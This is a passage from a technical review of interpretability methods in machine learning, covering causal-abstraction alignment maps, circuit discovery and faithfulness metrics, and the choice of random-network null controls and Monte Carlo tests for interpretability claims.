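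Flexible maps did not work for every proposed algorithm. Another algorithm stored only the first vector, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. A reversible network could reach over 99% on a training set of 1,000 interventions, but no more than 55% on one of 1.28 million. So a map that exists in theory can be too complicated for a particular reversible network to learn.

The language models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their task, indirect object identification, is to finish sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm uses this variable to choose the other name.

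When the maps were reversible networks, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. Orthogonal maps reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's ability at the task during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network gave near-perfect IIA from the start of training.

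In those experiments, the training and test sentences were different but shared the same names. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps for the largest model on one set of names and tested them on another, which changed the result for the random model:

| Pythia-410M | Orthogonal map | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, same names | Not close to perfect | About 100% |
| Random weights, new names | No alignment | No alignment |
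| Trained, same names | Close to perfect | About 100% |
| Trained, new names | Reasonably high | About 100% |

### How the map can do the computing

The random model's activations still contain the information in the sentence. The map is trained on a million interventions with the right answers, so it can learn to compute who is giving and store the result in the coordinates that the intervention copies. After the intervention, the inverse map has the names from the base sentence and the copied value from the source. It can select the right name and produce an activation that the random layers happen to turn into that name. This requires only that the random layers respond to the same activation in the same way every time, so they don't need to represent anything about giving.

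This would also explain the failure on new names. In a random model, the link between an activation and the output "Juana" is arbitrary, so the map has to learn it separately for each name. A trained model has a systematic way of turning its activations into names, which the map can reuse.

The map's training loss is consistent with this account. For the smallest random model, it stayed flat for about 2,000 steps and then dropped suddenly, as often happens when a network learns to solve a problem.

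### Three ways to restrain the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which have much less capacity to solve a task. The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use one of two algorithms, "(A and B) or (B and C)" or "B and (A or C)", which always give the same answers but have different intermediate steps. For a network trained to use the first, orthogonal maps gave nearly perfect IIA for the right algorithm at the second layer and about 0.75 for the wrong one. For a network trained to use the second, the wrong algorithm scored about 0.65. Maps built from reversible networks scored almost equally well on both algorithms, so they couldn't identify which one the network used.

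But this reply assumes that networks represent their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can use clearly non-linear representations, though it reports no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable this way. Linear maps are not completely safe either. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods sometimes scored above chance on random models. They also cite several papers that raise the concern that such methods may add information instead of revealing what the network does, including the paper on Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that learns how many coordinates to copy.

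Testing on new kinds of input is another option, and it worked well in the experiment with new names. The test has to change whatever the map could have memorized, and new sentences with the same names were not enough.

Researchers can also report how complicated the map had to be. In Pythia-410M, reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in the model's training, while eight-layer networks reached it from the start. Training therefore made the variable easier to find, even though the most flexible map showed no difference. Selectivity was meant to expose the same trade-off in probes, and Arora and colleagues (2024) had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control method to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

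### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

A linear map can also mislead when the network is fully trained, as in the subspace-patching illusion described by Makelov and colleagues (2024). In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but setting it to 1 would make the network produce a plural verb.

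A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a plural sentence, with activation (1, 0), to a singular one, with activation (−1, 0). The activations differ by (1, 1) along that direction, so the singular sentence's activation becomes (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, and the verb becomes plural. The network therefore appears to store grammatical number along the diagonal, even though the diagonal combines a coordinate that the network ignores with one that it does not normally use.

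*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the reply by Wu and colleagues (2024) that a network's real representation of number need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. In the example, the network could really represent number along the diagonal, which lies partly along the ignored coordinate. An intervention that uses an ignored direction is therefore not automatically an illusion.

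Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader problem that this reply doesn't settle. They call a feature a parasite if the map joins two directions that the network uses for unrelated things, one that separates the inputs and one that controls the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the inputs are separated cleanly enough, and that an orthogonal map can do so under stricter conditions.

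They demonstrated this with a false grammar rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular, so a competent model should never use the rule. In Pythia-1B, they found a direction that seemed to implement the rule, using a map only slightly more flexible than an orthogonal one (it could also stretch and skew two of the coordinates). Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man made a plural verb much more likely.

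The second case involved an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Orthogonal maps did not find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

To check whether Llama used what they had found with the map, the researchers moved activations around the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the sentences' activations already lay in the regions for their own verb forms.

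They then removed the two-dimensional space from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%. If Llama depended on this variable to carry, one would expect a much larger drop. The test isn't conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The map could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which doesn't happen in ordinary addition. This suggests that causal abstraction can be checked without a random network, by trying to align the trained model with an algorithm it almost certainly doesn't use. If this false algorithm gets a high IIA, a high IIA for the proposed algorithm is weak evidence that the model uses it. Like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, the false algorithm is a way to measure what the added component can achieve by itself.

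Even a correct algorithm may not have a unique location in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network and algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that exact agreement under interventions doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. Perfect IIA on a trained network can therefore support the claim that the network behaves like the algorithm without showing which activations carry out each step.

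## Do circuits beat random circuits and circuits found in random networks?

Circuits found in trained language models beat random circuits of the same size, usually by a wide margin. There is much less evidence on how they compare with circuits found in random networks, and the main study used networks with fewer than ten neurons. A bigger problem is that one trained network can contain many circuits that pass the same tests, so passing them doesn't show that a circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour.

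### How researchers find and score a circuit

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph. The nodes are its MLP layers and attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer). An edge connects two nodes if the later one receives the earlier one's output through the residual stream. The graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges that leads from the input to the output and is supposed to produce one behaviour.

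To run a circuit on its own, researchers ablate the edges outside it, meaning they replace the values those edges normally carry. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses averages, and resampling uses values from another prompt. For example, a model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. A resampling run might take the replacement values from the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973. These values are typical for the network but contain no information about 73.

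Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's. One version is

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(M(x)) - s(C(x)))^2\big]$$

where $M$ is the full network, $C$ is the circuit, and $s$ scores an output on the task. Here a lower value means a more faithful circuit. Other versions compare the two sets of output probabilities, or rescale the result so that 1 is a perfect match.

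ACDC, a popular discovery method, goes through the edges one at a time and deletes those whose ablation barely changes the output. EAP and EAP-IG are faster because they estimate each edge's effect from gradients.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained network tests whether the choice of edges matters. A separate control, running the discovery method on a network with random weights, tests whether the method also finds circuits where nothing was learned. Passing the first test is little evidence of passing the second, because a random network also sends more of its signal along some paths than others. A good method might therefore find a circuit there that easily beats random circuits in the same network.

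### Six known circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual criteria for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from short programs, so the right circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models, two of them in toy transformers and two in GPT-2 small. In the toy transformers, the induction circuit continues repeated sequences, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The GPT-2 small circuits are the ones for indirect object identification (IOI) and for the year comparison above.

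Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's score.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. Removing one of the circuit's own edges should usually have a larger effect.

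| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year comparison | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal, because the main results list it as minimal but the appendix reports that fewer than half its edges stood out from the random ones. None of the four discovered circuits came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit outperformed GPT-2 on 24% of examples, and the induction circuit outperformed its network on 3%. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a circuit passes if the test fails to detect a dependence, and the induction data contained only 40 sequences.

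The researchers also compared each discovered circuit with 100 random ones, built from random paths between input and output. A circuit passed at the 5% significance level if it was more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and year-comparison circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed when the random circuits contained 30% of the edges.

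Ablating each of the four circuits also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the remaining edges. When the random circuits could include the circuit's own edges, ablating the docstring circuit was no longer clearly more damaging. Oddly, for the two GPT-2 circuits under resampling, ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

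They describe the discovered circuits as far from random, but also far from ideal. About half the edges in the year-comparison circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making either circuit less faithful.

### Why random edges are easy to beat

In a larger comparison, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. Every circuit outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of edges.

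But these random sets did not have to connect the input to the output. In the largest model, a circuit kept about 2.8% of the edges on average. If the task needs one particular path of three edges, a random set of that size has a probability of about 0.028³, or one in 46,000, of containing the whole path. A circuit could therefore miss much of the real mechanism and still beat every random set. The random circuits Shi and colleagues used are a fairer comparison because they are made of complete paths.

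A more demanding test compares a circuit with other edges that also seem important. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran this test for the distinction between people and things. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" could be followed by a thing. The researchers ranked the edges of four language models with EAP-IG, then kept the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect. That set contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Random sets of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero.

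They then ablated the 20 top-ranked edges and compared the damage with that from other sets of 20. Some of these were neighbouring ranks, such as 21–40 and 41–60, up to rank 200. Another 100 sets were random samples from the same range. The table shows the faithfulness that remained:

| Model | Top 20 ablated | Most damaging neighbouring ranks | Most damaging random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
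| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

The top 20 edges matter more than the next 180, but none of the alternative sets contained any of the top 20, so one or two crucial edges could account for the whole difference. One candidate is the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which was among the most important in all four models. Replacing a few of the 20 at a time would show how many are needed.

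Punzo and colleagues also removed the top 20 edges and searched for a backup circuit. The best one they found had a faithfulness of 0.056. This adds little to the ablation result, because the faithfulness of the entire remaining network was already close to zero.

Beating random edges doesn't show that a circuit will work on new examples either. On examples with different sentences and different possible answers, the full models were still 84% to 94% accurate, but the circuits were 5% to 52% accurate.

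### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

The first was to list all the circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and then all the ways to describe their neurons as logic gates. There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 descriptions each. One reason for the large number is that the cut-off between "true" and "false" activations can be put in different places. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.2 it computes "A or B", and with a cut-off of 0.7 it computes "A and B".

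The second was to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched its steps. The researchers tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Some of these explanations differ only in wording. In another XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas fitted perfectly. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and another combines "both" with "neither". The two formulas match the same neurons with "true" and "false" swapped, so it is debatable whether they are different algorithms. But this network also had two neurons that could each serve as "A or B", so that step could be assigned to either one.

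When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A classifier trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues found that some untrained random networks happened to compute a logic gate, and that these networks also had multiple explanations. They don't say how many networks computed one. A perfect circuit is therefore not evidence of training. It could still be a correct explanation, because these networks really did compute the gate, whereas a sentiment probe that works on a random BERT is a false discovery.

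*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The evidence for this is weaker than for SAEs or probes. Running ACDC on a language model with random weights would be closer to the SAE experiments. Faithfulness could still be measured, because it compares a circuit's output with the network's own output, even if that output is useless. The result would show how small and faithful a circuit can be when the network has learned nothing.

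### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

The same ambiguity appears in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the IOI task under zero ablation. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

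The circuits are less independent than this suggests. When the researchers removed the first circuit's edges from GPT-2, the rest of the network chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing would. It still contained more than 90% of the second circuit, so either some of the 96 shared edges are essential to that circuit or the other active edges interfere with it.

Small changes to the discovery method also produce different circuits. ACDC normally visits the attention heads in each layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues varied the order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

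### How two paths produce two circuits

Redundancy can explain why discovery methods find different circuits. Imagine a network that answers "yes" when the sum of two paths, P and Q, is positive. On typical inputs, P contributes 1 and Q contributes 3. If zero ablation sets either path's contribution to zero, the total is still positive, so each path alone is an accurate circuit on these inputs, even though the two share no edges.

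Removing one path at a time would suggest that neither is necessary. A method that prunes whenever the answer stays the same would delete the first path it visited and keep the other, so the result would depend on the order of visits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this situation, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect, overdetermination.

Chen and colleagues found a more complicated example in GPT-2, where three edges on their own produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, so they aren't simply two parallel paths, but the result still shows that testing edges one at a time can miss their joint importance.

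Redundancy can also cause faithfulness to favour the worse circuit. Suppose there is a tenth input, on which P still contributes 1 but Q contributes −0.5:

| | Total on nine typical inputs | Total on the tenth input | Answers that match the network | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4 | 0.5 | | |
| P only | 1 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8.1 |
| Q only | 3 | −0.5 | 9 of 10 | 1.0 |

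Q is more faithful by squared error because its totals are closer to the network's, but P gives the right answer more often. If the missing path is ablated to its average value instead of zero, Q matches the network exactly, because P always contributes the same amount.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often this happens in practice. They took pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and calculated which was more faithful on one set of prompts, then tested which gave better answers on new prompts. A better answer was one that agreed with the full model in three of the four language-model tasks, and a correct one in the fourth, the year comparison.

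Under resampling, the circuit rated more faithful gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. These gaps were mostly small, averaging one or two percentage points, and with 100 test prompts, some of the reversals are probably noise. The gaps were larger when the researchers altered known circuits and calculated faithfulness with zero ablation. For the year comparison, the circuit rated more faithful was then worse in 53.4% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 points.

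The researchers attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating the excluded edges also changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit, so a circuit can score well because the replacement values happen not to disrupt it. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness consistently ranked in the wrong order and restored the network's normal values on some of the excluded edges, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them.

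The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and some attempts restored 80% of the eligible edge groups, which undoes much of the ablation. In 60 cases, restoring only about 5% was enough. In each case, the same restoration also had to work on new prompts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Testing how often the same search overturns correct rankings would make the result easier to interpret.

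### One mechanism behind many circuits

One reply is that different circuits can express the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by extracting circuits for the same copying task from prompts grouped into bands by how common their tokens were. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, where 1 means identical. Repeated runs on the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so most of the apparent specialization came from the extraction process.

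The differences also had little to do with token frequency. Adding the edges found in only one band to those common to all conditions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The attention heads known to perform this kind of copying were mostly in the shared part.

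This result would mean little if the tests could not detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. They first confirmed by ablation that these two rules relied on different components in six of the models. The same tests found a difference in those six models.

Their conclusion also depends on testing individual edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Keeping these extra edges raised the apparent accuracy of the copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

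Some of Chen and colleagues' own results fit the idea of a shared mechanism. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. When the researchers removed the chain's three edges from IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. A search that excluded these edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

Chen and colleagues still argue that no edge is indispensable, because the search succeeded without these three when they split the task by word order. But splitting the task makes it easier. In "Mary and John went for a walk, and John gave an apple to", the answer is the first name. If every example has this order, a circuit can copy the first name without identifying the giver. So the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 can do the full task without those edges.

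## How should a null be chosen, and what follows from passing or failing?

A good null model keeps everything that could produce a result for an uninteresting reason and removes only the structure that the claim is about. Each null tests one alternative explanation, so passing it leaves the others open. Failing it means the result is not evidence for the claim, but the problem may be the metric, the method or the claim itself.

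### What each null rules out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several nulls and recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each addresses a different question. The table also includes some nulls from other studies. Its last column gives the explanation a researcher can reject if the trained network does clearly better than the null.

| Null | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
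|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The architecture and the data | The architecture and the data produce the result without training |
| Norm-matched random weights | Also the overall size of each trained weight matrix | The result comes from the size of the weights, whatever their arrangement |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the network learned about each token on its own | The embeddings already contain the result, and any later layers would pass it on |
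| One block re-initialized | All the other layers | This block makes no difference to the result |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | Any other set of directions would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The network, the inputs and the number of examples per label | The method can fit any labels, or found a match by chance |
| Shuffled inputs, such as text with its words in random order | The network and the word frequencies | Individual words produce the result, whatever their order |
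| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture, the data and the early part of training | The result was there before the network learned the skill in question |
| Network trained on another task | The general effects of training | Any trained network would give the same result |

Some of these nulls suit only certain claims. Rotating the activations makes no difference to a linear probe trained afterwards, because the probe can rotate its own weights to match. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports the same problem with linear CKA, a popular score for how similar two networks' activations are. The researchers fitted a linear map from one network's activations to another's, then added a random rotation. The rotated map predicted the second network's activations worse than a constant guess would, with an explained variance of about −0.96, but the CKA score did not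 change. A random rotation is therefore a useful null for a claim about particular neurons or a particular map, provided the score can change under rotation.

Re-initializing one block gives the later layers activations unlike those they received in training, so a lower score may reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of something that block computes.

A null must also preserve whatever should stay the same if the claim is true. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a grammatical feature should survive suitable changes of wording, while a feature for a single word need not. Swapping "dogs" for "cats" is therefore a fair test of a latent for plural nouns, but not of a latent for "dogs".

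Finally, a null can only test the effect of what it changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matched latents between SAEs trained from different random seeds and tested whether the effect of removing a latent carried over to its match. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. When the researchers shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs did. The matching clearly matters, but the researchers note that the comparison doesn't isolate any effect of training the decoder, because every SAE was fully trained.

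### A null that every concept beats

Shuffling is often the null that takes the least compute, and it can be far too easy to beat. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on physics-informed neural networks, which take a position $x$ and a time $t$ and output $u(x,t)$, the solution of a differential equation, such as the temperature along a heated rod. Each latent has a value at every point in space and time. The paper correlated these values with concepts such as the steepness of the solution, calculated from a reference solution and not from the network's own output.

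An obvious null shuffles a concept's values among the grid points. Every concept beat this null by more than five standard deviations. With the 4,000 points used for evaluation, the correlation between a latent and a shuffled concept has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. Two smooth functions can correlate much more strongly than that. Between −1 and 1, for example, $x$ and $x^3$ have a correlation of 0.92. Shuffling destroys the concept's smoothness, so this null tests only whether the latent and the concept are both smooth, which would be true for almost any network.

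Patil and colleagues therefore compared each network with five untrained networks and 15 trained on different equations. Each network had its own SAE and probes. A concept passed if the network's score for it was above the 95th percentile of the other 20 scores. Of 25 concepts from six equations, 13 passed when scored by the best single latent and 16 when scored by a linear probe on the whole layer. If training made no difference, we would expect only one or two to pass.

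The largest gaps were for the individual terms of an equation, which a network must balance against each other to solve it. In the network for Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, a probe explained 66% of the variation in the diffusion term, compared with a 95th percentile of 7% for the null networks. The researchers then wrote down five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. For the diffusion term in a new version of Burgers' equation, the probe explained 99% of the variation, against 15% for the null. One of the five predictions was that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would fail to beat the null by the required margin.

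Mixing two kinds of null network makes failures harder to interpret. To pass, a network has to beat at least 19 of the 20 null networks, so a pass is evidence against both "no training is needed" and "any training will do". But when a concept fails, the combined percentile doesn't show whether the untrained networks or the ones trained on other equations did as well as the network being tested. Reporting the two groups separately would show this without further experiments.

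### Matching more of the trained network

Random weights differ from trained ones in many ways, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference matters. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this by making random layers that share a single property with the trained layer. In image classifiers, they measured the share of variance in a layer's input that a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. In 10 of 13 trained models, the average layer preserved less of its input than a random layer did.

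They copied one property at a time from the trained layer to the random one. A weight matrix picks out certain directions in its input and stretches each by some amount. One control copied the directions (the singular vectors) and another copied the amounts (the singular values). A third adjusted each channel's offset so that it was active as often as the trained channel. For models with batch normalization, a step that rescales activations, a fourth control copied the trained scale and shift. The table shows the change relative to a random layer, averaged over layers, for three of the models:

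| Model | Fully trained | Directions copied | Stretching copied | Activity rate copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| ResNet50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| ResNet18, trained on small images | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |

In AlexNet, matching the activity rate alone reproduces 86% of the average gap, so random layers that are active as often as the trained ones lose nearly as much of the image. A comparison with only ordinary random weights might have suggested instead that the trained layers had learned to discard particular parts of the image. No single control accounted for the gap in every model.

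In ResNet50, the scores of trained and random layers differ by only 0.003 on average, but copying the directions raises the score and copying the other properties lowers it. These effects may largely cancel in the trained network. Similar results in trained and random networks are therefore weak evidence that training changed nothing.

A null that matches the trained network more closely also copies more of what the network learned, and one that copied every property would be the trained network itself. Activity rates, for example, are partly a product of training. In AlexNet, the control that matches them therefore narrows down which learned property the gap reflects, but it doesn't show that the gap is spurious. Spiridonov and colleagues add that this is an association, not proof of a cause.

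SAE researchers could use the same approach. Matching weight norms does not match activation statistics, such as the few huge values that inflate explained variance in trained language models. Adjusting the random network's activations to match would show how much of any difference in reconstruction comes from these values.

### Untrained networks as cases for an AI interpreter

Language models now write many of the explanations in interpretability research, and they can usually produce one whether or not there is anything to explain. If all the test cases are trained networks, an interpreter that makes up a plausible task for each one will never be tested on a network that has learned no task, where every such answer would be wrong.

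*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what each network had learned to do. Several of the experiments included untrained networks, and the prompt always allowed "untrained" as an answer. Claude gave that answer for all 10 untrained networks, so it wasn't inventing a task for every set of weights it was given.

That control could not detect a subtler problem, which was that many answers about trained networks came from Claude's expectations:

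- **Language models.** Kundu trained three small models on Python code, romanized Japanese and English. Claude answered "English" all 15 times. If Kundu had tested only the English model, it would have scored five out of five.
- **Control tasks.** Kundu trained networks on four standard tasks and padded them all to 8 inputs and 4 outputs, which happens to be the shape used for a task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. After a change to 10 inputs and 5 outputs, it named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 attempts.

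Only networks trained on other tasks could expose these errors. In Kundu's test on Atari games, a game passed if Claude named it correctly in at least three of five attempts and gave its name in at most five of the 15 attempts on the other games. Pong, Freeway and Breakout passed, but Ms. Pac-Man failed because Claude never named it correctly.

The untrained networks were also easier to recognize than they needed to be. Standard software draws a layer's initial weights from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For eight inputs, the limits are about ±0.354, and Claude cited such limits in some of its answers. Shuffling a trained network's weights would remove this clue while keeping realistic values.

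Another control was almost trivial. Kundu reordered the hidden neurons, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, to see whether Claude's answers would stay the same. But Claude looked at the weights row by row and column by column, and reordering doesn't change which values belong to each input or output, so the control mostly measured how much Claude's answers varied between attempts.

The same precautions would help with auto-interpretability. Researchers could let the explainer answer "no clear pattern" and mix in latents from a noise control without revealing which they are. The share of those latents that received confident descriptions would measure how often the explainer describes patterns that aren't there.

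### How many random networks are enough?

Random networks differ from one another, so a single comparison can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a Monte Carlo test. A researcher runs the method on the trained network to get a score $T$, then on $B$ randomized networks to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as large as } T}{B + 1}$$

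Suppose the trained network is compared with $B = 20$ random networks. If none of them reaches its score, $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. If one does, $p = 2/21$, or about 0.095. The trained network must therefore beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. With $B = 100$, the result is still significant if up to four random networks reach its score, because 5/101 is just under 0.05.

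The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more draw, equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/21. The same reasoning works for any $B$, so a test with few random networks is valid but coarse. With one random network, $p$ can never be below 1/2.

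The test takes little compute for many methods, because rotating activations or re-initializing a block requires no training of the network. SAEs take more because a new one has to be trained for each random network. At 12 hours per SAE, as in the frozen-baseline experiments, training 20 of them would take 10 days on one processor. Scoring more latents from the same random network can't replace training more SAEs, because it measures that network's average more precisely but doesn't show how much random networks vary.

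The null also has to repeat any selection the researcher made. If 73,728 latents had independent, normally distributed random scores, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average. A researcher who reports the best latent should compare it with the best latent from each null run, not with a typical one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this when it looked for latents that separated two groups of prompts. It compared the largest observed difference with the largest difference after each shuffle of the group labels.

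The choice of score also mattered in that study. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation made the shuffled labels score better than the real ones, because reconstruction noise dominated the standard deviation under random labels. The study used the raw difference instead.

A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. The random-BERT paper predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160M's activations, and the final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, even though the random layers preserved most of the location information in the embeddings. The difference between the two scores measures what training added, and researchers should report it along with the p-value.

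### Explanations as answers to questions

Beating a random network is a low bar, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. An interpretability task then has three parts: the questions and how much weight each gets, the explanations that are allowed, and a measure of how wrong an answer is (the discrepancy). Existing methods already make these choices, usually without saying so:

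| Method | Questions | Allowed explanations | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Which label goes with this activation? | Simple classifiers | Classification error |
| Circuit discovery | What does the network output? | Subsets of the network, with the rest ablated | Difference between output probabilities |
| Causal abstraction | What does the network output after an interchange intervention? | Alignments between an algorithm and the network | Share of wrong predictions |

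The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is a question drawn according to its weight and $D$ is the discrepancy. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is $1 - L(e)$, so an accuracy of 0.93 means an average error of 0.07.

Auto-interpretability also fits this scheme. The questions are whether a latent is active on various pieces of text, and the allowed explanations are short written descriptions. The questions don't cover the latent's origin or effects.

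A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that leaves out a node treats it as 0.

| | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | $X = 0$, with $A$ set to 1 | $X = 0$, with $B$ set to 1 |
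|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
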